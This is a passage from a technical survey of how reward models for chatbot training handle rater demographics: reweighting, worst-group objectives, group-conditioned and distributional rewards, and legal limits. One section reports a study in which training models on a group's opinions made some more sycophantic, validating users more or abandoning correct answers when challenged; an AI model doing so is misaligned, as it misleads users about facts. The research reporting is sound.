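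Training on fewer raters may also have helped for reasons unrelated to demographics. All the models received the same number of updates, so each of the panel's pairs appeared about 20 times and each pair in the full dataset about twice. Among the preference-trained models, those with smaller datasets ranked higher, and the two versions that used every rater were close together at the bottom. Sana and colleagues found that the small datasets had changed the models more, so they retrained with fewer updates to even out the changes. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, but each of the panel's pairs still appeared about 12 times.

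Testing a panel of 145 raters drawn at random, without quotas, would distinguish these explanations. If it did as well as the quota panel, representativeness would not be the cause. The paper mentions random baselines when it explains how to estimate selection probabilities, but it reports no results for one.

The panel's membership is another reason for doubt. Only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US group, 27 were in the UK, and most of the rest were elsewhere. The panel matched American demographics with people who mostly lived outside the US, yet it beat the model trained on the US sample 57.6% of the time on principles that Americans had chosen. It did match more attributes than the US sample, which PRISM balanced only on age, gender and ethnicity, but the result is still odd if closeness to the American public drives the scores.

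The comparison between weighted and unweighted training is cleaner, because both used the same pairs for the same number of updates. Its confidence interval runs from 50.6% to 53.4%, so the improvement is probably real but small. However, the paper describes evening out prolific raters only for the panel and weighted versions, which could account for some of the gain. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so giving a rater more weight gives more weight to their topics as well as their judgments.

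All of these results depend on the judgment of a model, GPT-5.2. Its repeated rankings agreed well with one another, but no one compared its verdicts with people's. It also chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, a slight preference but larger than the weighted model's advantage. The experiment weakly supports using weights and gives no good reason to prefer a single panel.

### Equal weights and the worst-served group

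Population shares are only one possible target. A designer could give every group the same total weight, however many members it has:

| Weights | Each rater in group A | Each rater in group B | Support for X | Effective number of raters (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 58% | 1,000 |
| Population shares | 0.69 | 2.25 | 49.25% | 719 |
| Equal per group | 0.63 | 2.50 | 47.5% | 640 |

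The choice matters little in the example because the two groups are close in size, but it matters far more when one group is small. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two groups of simulated users with different tastes and varied the ratio between them. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices correctly 70% of the time and the larger group's 67%. At ten to one, it was right for 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. If the real population were split ten to one, training on equal numbers would raise accuracy for the minority by 28 points and lower overall accuracy only from 69% to 67%. This result is the best argument for departing from population shares, though it comes from one pair of simulated groups.

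Chakraborty and colleagues went further and proposed training the model for whichever group it serves worst. Their method clusters users by the choices they make and fits a reward model to each cluster, so it needs no demographic data. At every training step, it finds the cluster with the lowest reward and improves the language model for that cluster. Formally, it seeks the model $\pi$ that maximises $\min_u F_u(\pi)$, where $F_u$ is the average reward for cluster $u$ minus the usual penalty for diverging from the original model.

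In the running example, suppose the trained model writes X a fraction $q$ of the time. We can measure how well it serves a group by the chance that a random member gets the reply they prefer, which is $0.35 + 0.30q$ in group A and $0.70 - 0.40q$ in group B. This objective maximizes the lower of the two chances, which gives $q = 0.5$, where both are 50%. The calculation doesn't use the population shares, so the answer would be the same if group B were 1% of the population.

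In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and three pairs of groups, training on data in which the larger group outnumbered the smaller ten to one gave a model that beat the starting model only about 45% of the time for the smaller group. Training on equal numbers from each group raised this win rate to between 52% and 54%, and the worst-group objective raised it to between 56% and 60%. The larger groups did about as well as before. The difference between equal numbers and the worst-group objective is uncertain, because GPT-4 played the users and judged the answers, and each comparison used only 50 prompts.

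In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar goal with weights that change during training. Each time the model trains on an example from a group, that group's weight grows by a factor that depends on the loss, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Groups that the model predicts badly therefore gain influence. The researchers compared this with weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's size, which gives each group equal total weight. The fixed weights helped when groups differed in size, but did nothing when groups were equally large and one was harder to learn. The adaptive weights helped in both cases. The adaptive weights also improved the fit for the worst-served of five countries when they trained a small Gemma model on international survey answers.

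Ramesh and colleagues concede that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and that it offers little when groups are balanced and similarly difficult. A high loss is also an unreliable sign of neglect. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a group below the maximum loss can still be far from the best result possible for it. For example, one group's members might disagree so much that no model could get its loss below 0.65, while another group has a loss of 0.60 that could be reduced to 0.30. The objective would still prioritize the first group, even though only the second could improve.

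Brodkey and colleagues instead compare each group's outcome with the best it could have had. In ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, a method that learned one mix of coffees for everyone raised average satisfaction above the level from random serving but lowered it in several groups. For the worst-served group, the best mix would have been worth 1.28 times what the group got, compared with 1.12 times under random serving. The raters were the whole population here, so there was no sampling skew to remove. Brodkey and colleagues' own method reduced the figure to 1.08 by serving groups differently, which reweighting a single reward cannot do.

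A less drastic option is to keep population shares and add a minimum. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise benefit to the target population while keeping a protected group's benefit above a set level. In the example, always writing Y serves the population best but gives only 35% of group A the reply they prefer. With a minimum of 40%, the model would write X one time in six, and group B's figure would fall from 70% to 63%. The designer has to choose the minimum, but that choice is at least visible.

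Designers can also use weights to decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with AI-predicted preferences and uses a limited budget to replace some of them with people's real answers. The method gives more weight to improving a label if it belongs to someone whose preferences are currently predicted badly, or to a group the designer has prioritised. One parameter sets the balance between raising average quality and helping the worst-represented person. Replacing 20% of the labels closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between training on AI labels alone and training on only correct labels. The test used synthetic people, so the percentages may not hold for real ones. But the approach uses weights to reduce prediction error, which weighting a finished dataset cannot do.

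### Missing combinations and poor proxies

Quotas on single attributes can leave out whole combinations of them. Suppose half the population are women, half are over 50, and the two are unrelated. A panel of 50 younger women and 50 older men meets both quotas but contains no older women. Democratic Preference Optimization sets its quotas one attribute at a time. Raking, a common survey method, also treats attributes separately, adjusting the weights for each in turn until the sample matches the population's shares on every attribute.

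The obvious remedy is to weight every combination of attributes separately, but the combinations soon outnumber the raters. Seven attributes with four categories each make 16,384 combinations, and PRISM has 1,394 usable raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the same dilemma for methods that fit a reward to each group, where small groups have too little data and broad groups hide differences among their members. A designer can weight a few combinations that seem likely to matter, such as age with religion for questions about family life, but this requires knowing in advance where the differences lie.

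The other objection is that demographic attributes are poor proxies for values. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. Weighting removes only the bias that comes from having the wrong mix of groups, and most of the bias in those polls evidently had another source. When groups agree, weighting leaves the result unchanged and only makes it less precise. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters on which of two actions was preferable in a given situation, and found similar average choices in every demographic group it recorded, though averages over many situations could hide differences that cancel out.

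This objection is weaker if the aim is to get the total right. In the running example, group membership accounts for only 12% of the variation in people's choices, so it is a poor guide to what any one person wants. But the sample was split 80 to 20 between the groups, and that wrong mix moved support for X by almost 9 points and changed the winner.

The objection has more force when raters differ from other members of their own group. For instance, people who sign up to rate chatbots may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. If support for X were just 2 points higher among group B's raters than in group B as a whole, the weighted total would put X ahead again. Careless answers can have a similar effect. If a quarter of group B's raters answered at random, the group's measured support for X would rise from 30% to 35%. That would add 1 point to the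 unweighted total but 2.25 points to the weighted one, again enough to change the winner. In practice, when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

A designer can look for such differences by giving the raters some questions from a high-quality national survey and comparing their answers with the public's, group by group. If the answers match within each group, demographic weights are probably adequate for similar topics. Otherwise, the designer can also weight by the survey answers or recruit the kinds of people who are missing. Either change would make the raters more typical of the public. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that whether raters also have a right to decide for the public depends on what their answers are used for.

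## Conditioning the reward on the user's group

Correction and reweighting both produce one reward for everyone, so either X or Y has to score higher. Choosing one is unavoidable when everyone will read the same text, such as an official leaflet. But a chatbot writes a separate reply to each user, and a group-conditioned reward trains it to give different replies to groups that want different things.

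In the running example, the best single reply is Y, which suits 50.75% of the population. Giving X to group A and Y to group B suits 65% of group A and 70% of group B, or 67.25% overall. Compared with Y for everyone, group A gains 30 points and group B loses nothing. No weighting of a single reward can achieve this, because any change that improves the result for one group worsens it for the other.

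*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also gives an economic argument for treating users differently. It models several AI companies with their own aims, competing for users who want different things. Each company commits to a way of responding, and each user picks the company that helps them most. The model assumes that a company's interests split into separate parts, one per user, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted sum of the companies' parts for that user, with no negative weights. If companies can tailor their responses, competition then gives every user nearly as much as a perfectly aligned model would, using the information that all the companies share. If each company has to treat everyone alike, the market can settle into a state where the models reveal nothing useful, because a company may withhold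 information from everyone if it dislikes what some users would do with it. The result depends on users knowing which company serves them best, and it concerns tailoring to individuals, for which a group is only a rough substitute.

Even with perfect group predictions, conditioned replies are wrong for the 32.75% of people who disagree with most of their own group. The exaggerating model from the example would choose the same replies, since it also predicts that most of group A prefers X and most of group B prefers Y. But its predictions of 90% and 10% imply that only 10% of replies would be wrong, which understates the value of asking users what they want. Suppose that answering a question is a fifth as bad for a user as getting the wrong reply. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong reply exceeds 20%. The true chance is 35% in group A and 30% in group B, so the system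 should ask users in both groups, but it would ask neither if it relied on the model's predictions.

Training can further disadvantage people who disagree with their group's majority. An accurate reward for group A is about 0.62 higher for X than for Y. With the earlier illustrative setting of $\beta = 10$, a model that wrote X and Y equally often before training would afterwards write X for group A's members 99.8% of the time, so the 35% who prefer Y would hardly ever see it.

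### Labels, adapters and learned representations

The easiest way to condition a reward is to put the group in the prompt. *P-GenRM* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI judge to predict which of two new replies a user would prefer, given the user's basic demographics and some replies they liked before. Prompting requires no training and works for any group the designer can name, but it relies on what the language model already associates with the group's label.

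A designer with enough data can train a reward model for each group. *PAFO* (2026) starts from a reward model trained on everyone's choices, which mostly learns the majority's preferences, and continues training a copy on the minority's choices alone. Because the copy starts from the shared model, it only has to learn from the minority's smaller dataset how their preferences differ from the majority's.

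Separate models, like separate weights, become impractical when groups are combinations of attributes. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) reduces the number needed by training an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, for each category of an attribute. The model adds together the effects of the adapters that match a user's profile, so 28 adapters would cover all 16,384 combinations in the earlier example of seven attributes. Adapters trained separately may interact unpredictably, so the method trains those in each profile jointly. The method still assumes that the effect of being both old and religious is roughly the sum of the two separate effects.

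Some of the best technical results come from *CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't assign its adapters to particular groups. The system turns a profile into a sentence, such as one describing a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand, and converts the sentence into a list of numbers. A small component called a router combines these numbers with the content of the conversation and picks two of eight adapters. Similar groups can therefore share adapters, which helps with groups that were missing from the training data.

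Using Qwen3-8B, this system correctly predicted 50.6% of answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Ordinary retraining of the whole model reached 45.5%, and putting the profile in the original model's prompt reached 34.9%. On profiles held out of training, the system's accuracy fell only to 48.1%. Accuracy was 47.1% without demographic information in the router, so demographic routing added about 3.6 points and the rest of the improvement came from other sources. On PRISM prompts, GPT-4o rated the trained system's replies better than the original model's about three-quarters of the time, but no users judged them.

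A further option is to drop demographic labels and learn a representation of each user. Halpern and colleagues explain that one person seldom supplies enough choices to train a whole reward model, so these methods have users share most of it. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the reward for user $n$ is a mixture of $K$ shared rewards $v_k$:

$$r_n(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(x, y), \qquad w_{nk} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk} = 1.$$

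Everyone's choices help train the shared rewards $v_k$, and only the weights $w_{nk}$ are personal. If one reward favours replies like X and another favours replies like Y, a member of group A who keeps choosing replies like Y ends up with a high weight on the second reward.

### Stated and inferred groups

A system that conditions on demographics has to find out which group a user belongs to. Users can state their group, so they know what the system has on record and can correct it. Otherwise the system can infer the group from what they write, which spares them a question but may happen without their knowledge. Even users who state their group give only limited permission to use it. For example, someone who mentions being Catholic while asking for a Lent recipe has not asked for different answers about politics.

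Many language models will guess a user's demographics when asked, even without evidence. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, social class, location and education. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. Models that guessed usually described the writer as white, urban, well off and well educated, and most leaned toward male. Instructions that encouraged models to abstain greatly reduced the guessing. Because the study asked for guesses, it doesn't show how often models make them unprompted in ordinary conversations.

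A default guess can remove the whole benefit of conditioning. The table shows how many people in the running example get the reply they prefer under different policies.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y for everyone | 35% | 70% | 50.75% |
| Conditioned, group always right | 65% | 70% | 67.25% |
| Conditioned, group right 80% of the time | 59% | 62% | 60.35% |
| Conditioned, everyone taken for group A | 65% | 30% | 49.25% |

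If guesses are equally accurate for both groups, conditioning beats the best single reply once more than 52% of guesses are right. But any error rate above zero leaves group B worse off than giving everyone Y, since its members would then always get Y. If the system assumes everyone belongs to the larger group, the total falls below that of the best single reply and group B bears the entire loss. A designer who relies on inferred groups therefore needs to know how accurate the guesses are for each group.

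### Training a model for one group

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn a group's opinions and what else changes when they do. The researchers rewrote questions from OpinionQA as things a user might ask a chatbot, and generated replies that each argued for one of the survey's answers. They then adapted four open-weight models to 13 US groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status.

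Three methods produced 156 adapted versions in all. The first named the group in the prompt. The second, supervised training, taught the model to imitate replies that argued for the group's most common answer. The third, preference training, used pairs in which such a reply was preferred to one that argued for a different answer. The table covers new questions on which the groups' most common answers differed.

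| Method | Picks its own group's most common answer | Picks another group's |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised training | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Preference training | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Preference training raised the match with the intended group and slightly lowered the match with others, so the models learned something specific to the group rather than just drifting toward popular answers. The effect was largest for political groups. But the preference-trained models still missed their own group's most common answer on about 59% of these questions, and naming the group in the prompt had very little effect.

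The training data also overstates agreement within each group by design, because every pair favours the group's most common answer. A dataset built this way for group A would always mark X as preferred, even though 35% of the group chose otherwise. Zhao and colleagues accept this limitation and do not claim to reproduce the range of opinion within a group.

Groups benefited unequally from preference training, although the researchers gave all groups within a category the same questions and the same number of training pairs. On average, training improved the fit for all 13 groups, but it widened the gap between the best- and worst-served group in all five categories. For politics, gender and marital status, the choice of test questions could not explain the widening. The models fitted Democrats better than Republicans before training, and training roughly doubled the difference. They also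 fitted men better than women at first, but the fit for women improved about three times as much and ended up better than the fit for men. Conditioning can thus increase demographic skew while improving the fit for every group, and reporting only the improvement would hide the increase in skew.

Zhao and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or accuracy. They showed the models online forum posts about personal conflicts, choosing cases where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In a second test, they asked factual questions and then challenged the answers. They chose posts that gave little or no clue to the writer's group and left the group label out of the trained models' prompts, so any change came from the earlier training.

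The changes differed by group, often in opposite directions. After preference training, models adapted to Democrats validated the forum writers more, and models adapted to Republicans validated them less. The decrease appeared in all four base models and the increase in three. Models adapted to Democrats also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged, so they became more sycophantic in one way and less in another. An overall sycophancy score would hide such changes. In nine of the 52 preference-trained versions, the average across seven measures barely changed even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation.

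Zhao and colleagues note that more validation need not mean more flattery, since a model that has absorbed a group's views on family duty may simply judge a family quarrel differently. Their four models were all small, and they trained each version only once, so the exact pattern for a given group could change in a repeat. For a reward designer, the most important finding is that training on a group's opinions affected how models handled facts. Two users who disagree about immigration may reasonably get different replies on that subject, but neither should get a model that gives up correct answers more easily.

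### Why profiles make individuals look alike

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how a user profile affects predictions about individuals, using data from 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions, first with no information about the user and then with a profile giving details such as age, education and occupation. In five of the seven, the profile raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own by 0.03 to 0.27.

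The profile also pulled the model's answers toward the typical answers of each person's group. The model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's real answers were for 81% of people with GPT-5.1 and 83% with Qwen2.5-72B. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another group member, this happened about half the time. Shuffling the group labels confirmed that the pull in five models was toward the person's own group and not just toward the average of the whole sample.

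Some of this uniformity is unavoidable. If a model knows only that someone belongs to group A, it will make the same best guess for every member. A model that always gave a group's typical answers would score 100% on this measure, so a high score does not prove that the model is using the profile badly. However, five of the models also exaggerated the differences between groups, placing them further apart than the survey did. In one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the profile made the answers less accurate, and the model still placed 69% of people closer to their group's centre than they really were.

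When a conversation replaced the profile, the share of people whose predicted answers were pulled toward their group fell in all seven models, from an average of 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that systems should build up a history with each user instead of storing demographic labels. Their accuracy figures give this weaker support. GPT-5.1's answers correlated with people's own at 0.61 when it had a profile, 0.58 when it had nothing, 0.54 after a conversation about careers and 0.57 after one about investments. The conversations reduced the pull toward the group without making the answers more accurate. However, they were short and simulated, and a history is useful only if it contains evidence about the preference being predicted. Career advice probably reveals little about someone's views on religion.

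### Using a person's own choices and values

The main alternative is to condition on what a person has chosen or said they value. Group membership can still supply a starting guess, which the person's own choices then override. Suppose a member of group A made an earlier choice that is four times as likely from someone who prefers Y as from someone who prefers X. The chance that they prefer Y rises from 35% to 68%, and the best reply changes. Exaggerating the group's skew makes a system slower to learn that someone differs from their group. If the starting guess is the exaggerated 10%, the same choice raises it only to 31%, and it takes a second such choice to change the reply.

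*PRISM-X* provides the best test with real users. It trained a model on the PRISM participants' choices together with a learned representation of each participant. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned and compared this model blind with three others: one trained on everyone's pooled choices, an ordinary Llama model, and one with personal information in its prompt.

Participants picked the personalised model's opening reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the ordinary model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised model only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a diverse set of people, which doesn't require knowing who is asking. The advantage over the ordinary model was similar in conversations about controversial subjects, although one might expect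 personalisation to help more there.

Prompted models given only demographics received an average rating of 52. Those also given a summary of the person's stated preferences and past choices received 59, and the personalised model received 65. The prompted models' shorter replies explain much of their lower ratings. The study also used fairly small Llama models, and stronger models may make better use of a prompt.

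Stated values can also guide replies to questions a person has never faced. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a 57-item questionnaire to measure how much someone prioritises each of 19 values, such as achievement, security and tolerance. For each request for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies these ratings by the person's priorities, then instructs the model to reflect the two values with the highest products in its advice.

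The researchers measured success by having another model rate the values in each reply, then correlating the ratings with the person's priorities. The correlation was 0.13 both with no personal information and with demographics. It was 0.29 with the full value profile and higher, at 0.37, with only the two selected values. Adding adapters trained for those two values raised it to 0.52.

These figures probably overstate the benefit to users. The same questionnaire steered the replies and defined success, and users were not asked whether they preferred the advice they would have received. When people rated how strongly replies expressed the targeted values, prompting raised the average rating only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The method also worked less well for people who put power or status first, so value profiles are skewed too.

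A system can instead infer a reward from a few example choices without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved that a simplified version of the architecture behind language models can get some people's preferences wrong even with unlimited examples. The difficulty is that a choice shows which reply someone prefers but not how strongly. Their remedy is to record how long people take to decide, since strong preferences usually produce quick choices. If $z$ is 1 when a person picks $y_1$ and −1 when they pick $y_0$, and $t$ is the time they take, a standard model of decision-making gives

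$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{E[z]}{E[t]},$$

with the scale of the reward chosen to remove other constants.

In an experiment on food choices with 42 participants, a small model given 16 example choices predicted new participants' decisions with 63.1% accuracy. Adding response times raised this to 70.5%. Choosing between snacks is much simpler than choosing between two long replies, where slow reading or interruptions can also add time. The theory also averages over several people with the same reward, so it assumes the designer already knows which people share a reward.

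All these methods need more information from the user than a demographic label. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personalised reward models usually depend on a lasting user identifier or a log of past interactions. New users have neither, and few would answer 57 questions before asking for advice. A short statement of preferences may be a reasonable compromise because it stays useful for a long time. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that the statement they wrote two years earlier still reflected what they wanted from an AI system.

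Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to use their stated preferences or ratings they had given (an average of 74 out of 100) than to infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53). But a detailed value profile can reveal more about someone than their age or gender does, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that others could use it to write messages unusually persuasive to that person. They regard informed consent that the user can withdraw as a minimum condition for using such a profile.

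### Legal limits on sensitive attributes

European Union law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act allows developers to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 added the article, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sets out the main conditions: the processing must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the developer must delete the data after correcting the bias.

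These conditions fit correction and reweighting better than a group-conditioned reward. A developer can measure the skew, adjust the reward and delete the data, but a system that tailors replies by religion needs data on the user's religion for as long as it does so. Such tailoring would probably need another legal basis, such as explicit consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

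In the United States, the limits vary by state and by use. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act requires consent before a company processes sensitive data such as racial origin or religious beliefs. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or marital status, so a lender whose chatbot gave less encouraging answers to applicants of one race could break the law even if the applicants had volunteered their race.

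## Keeping disagreement in the reward as a distribution

A group-conditioned reward doesn't help when the user's group is unknown or the system isn't allowed to use that information. The designer can still record that people disagree and decide separately what to do about it.

The simplest way is to keep a single score for each reply and publish the split behind it. In the running example, the developer would report that 49.25% of people prefer X, with 65% in group A and 30% in group B, and would name the reference population. The group figures matter because, as with flattening, the total can be exactly right while the figure for every group is wrong. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, propose that such reports should, at a minimum, name the people whose judgments define success, explain how developers sampled them and collected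 their judgments, and give the number of respondents and the uncertainty for each group.

Publishing the split lets other people check the reward and adapt it. A company whose users are 30% group A and 70% group B could work out that only 40.5% of them prefer X. But publishing the split doesn't change what the model writes, because training still requires a rule for choosing between X and Y, and the score still ranks Y above X.

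### How a single score loses the split

Suppose support for Y is 50% plus a sliver, $\varepsilon$. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows that RLHF without a penalty for straying from the original model then writes Y every time, because Y has the higher score. The main game-theoretic rival, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), does the same. It looks for a model whose replies win at least half of all comparisons with any other model's replies. If one model writes Y with probability $p$ and its opponent does so with probability $q$, the first model wins with probability

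$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\,(p - q),$$

so its best choice is $p = 1$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A tiny shift in opinion can therefore switch the whole output from one reply to the other.

The usual penalty softens this. If the original model writes X and Y equally often, setting $\beta = 1$ in the earlier formula reproduces the split exactly, because the score gap is the logarithm of the odds. With three or more replies, this works only if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and a divided population's choices may not fit it.

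With more replies, the single score also has to combine conflicting rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks replies by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. With $M$ replies, the Borda count is a reply's average chance of beating another:

$$BC(y) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y').$$

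When raters compare every pair of replies equally often, the best-fitting scores reproduce each reply's average win rate. A reply's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the reply with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

Suppose people also rank a compromise reply, Z, alongside X and Y. A quarter of them rank Z first, and everyone else ranks it second. The share who prefer X to Y stays at 49.25%.

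| Reply | Favourite of | Average win rate against the other two | Output of RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Y | 35% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Z | 25% | 62.5% | 100% |

Z wins because it beats X by 60 to 40 and Y by 65 to 35. Many people would accept that result, but the Borda count can also favor a mediocre option. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally large groups that judge summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, yet medium ones win because they beat each of the others about 50.3% of the time.

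The Borda count can also fail a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need them.

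A reply's average win rate depends on its opponents, so the ranking also depends on which replies the developer puts in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options of 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the appearances between options was enough to alter the ranking. A developer can change the winner this way without changing anyone's preferences or how much they count, and a check of the raters' demographics would not reveal it.

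### A mean and a spread for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of scores for each reply. The simpler of their two versions gives reply $y$ a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and predicts choices with

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

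where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training works as in ordinary reward modelling. The other version spreads probability over a list of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a reply that some people love and others hate. In both, the spread stands for differences in how people judge a reply and would remain even with unlimited data.

A summary figure shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies themselves:

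$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + E[s(y)^2]}.$$

A low $r^2$ means that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, strongly affects the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. In the mean-and-spread version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without labelling which was which. A designer could look for a similar drop after pooling demographic groups. However, the test mixed two sets of instructions, and differences between demographic groups may be subtler.

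The spread also allows a cautious reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply at the first percentile of its distribution instead of at its mean. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, the better of their two versions favoured the harmful answer about half as often as an ordinary reward model did, but it was two points less accurate at recognising helpful replies to ordinary prompts. Applied to demographic disagreement, this caution would favour replies that no large group strongly dislikes, such as Z. It would do little to settle a choice between X and Y, since about half the population would prefer the other reply either way.

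A spread for each reply doesn't show who disagrees with whom. The formula treats the scores of X and Y as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like X are the ones who dislike Y.

Choices between pairs also leave the size of the spread undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Their remedy is to label each reply according to whether it clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of clearing the bars, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

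$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With bars at 0 and 1, for example, a reply that 70% of people find acceptable and 40% find good has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.29.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. Without the extra labels, models that predict a spread of rewards did about as well as ordinary ones. With the labels, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 73% to between 78% and 82% for small Llama models trained on one of the datasets. But the labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek judges, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger model's quality ratings. One model's label for a reply also doesn't show how people's opinions of it vary, so a designer who wants to measure demographic disagreement would have to collect these labels from people.

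### A small set of reward functions

A set of complete reward functions can record who disagrees with whom, because one function can score X high and Y low while another does the reverse. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* gives each function $r_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to one. The weighted share of functions that rank $y_1$ above $y_2$ is

$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)\big].$$

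The set is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share of people is at most $\varepsilon$. In the running example, a set containing one function that favours X, weighted 0.4925, and one that favours Y, weighted 0.5075, would be perfectly calibrated. A single function has to rank one reply first, so its squared error is at least $0.4925^2$, or about 0.24.

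Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, but an approximate set can be small because the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. We can see this by copying the preferences of $k$ people chosen at random. The expected squared error on a pair with support $p$ is then $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 people, it is at most 0.01, a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points, however large the population.

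Because real datasets don't contain anyone's complete preferences, the paper's training method fits one reward model to the vote shares, fits each subsequent model to the remaining errors, and readjusts all the weights after each addition. It needs no demographic data and no record of who cast which vote, but it needs several votes on each pair.

In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four Llama-based reward models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single fixed ranking could. The improvement tapered off at about six models. The models in a set also ranked replies differently from one another. One dataset contains scores from other models instead of human votes, and the other three average between 3.5 and 7.6 votes per pair. With four votes, the standard error on an evenly split pair is 25 percentage points. The paper proves that this noise adds the same expected amount to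 every set's measured error, so it doesn't favour one set over another. But the noise is too large to check closely how well a set reflects opinion on any particular pair.

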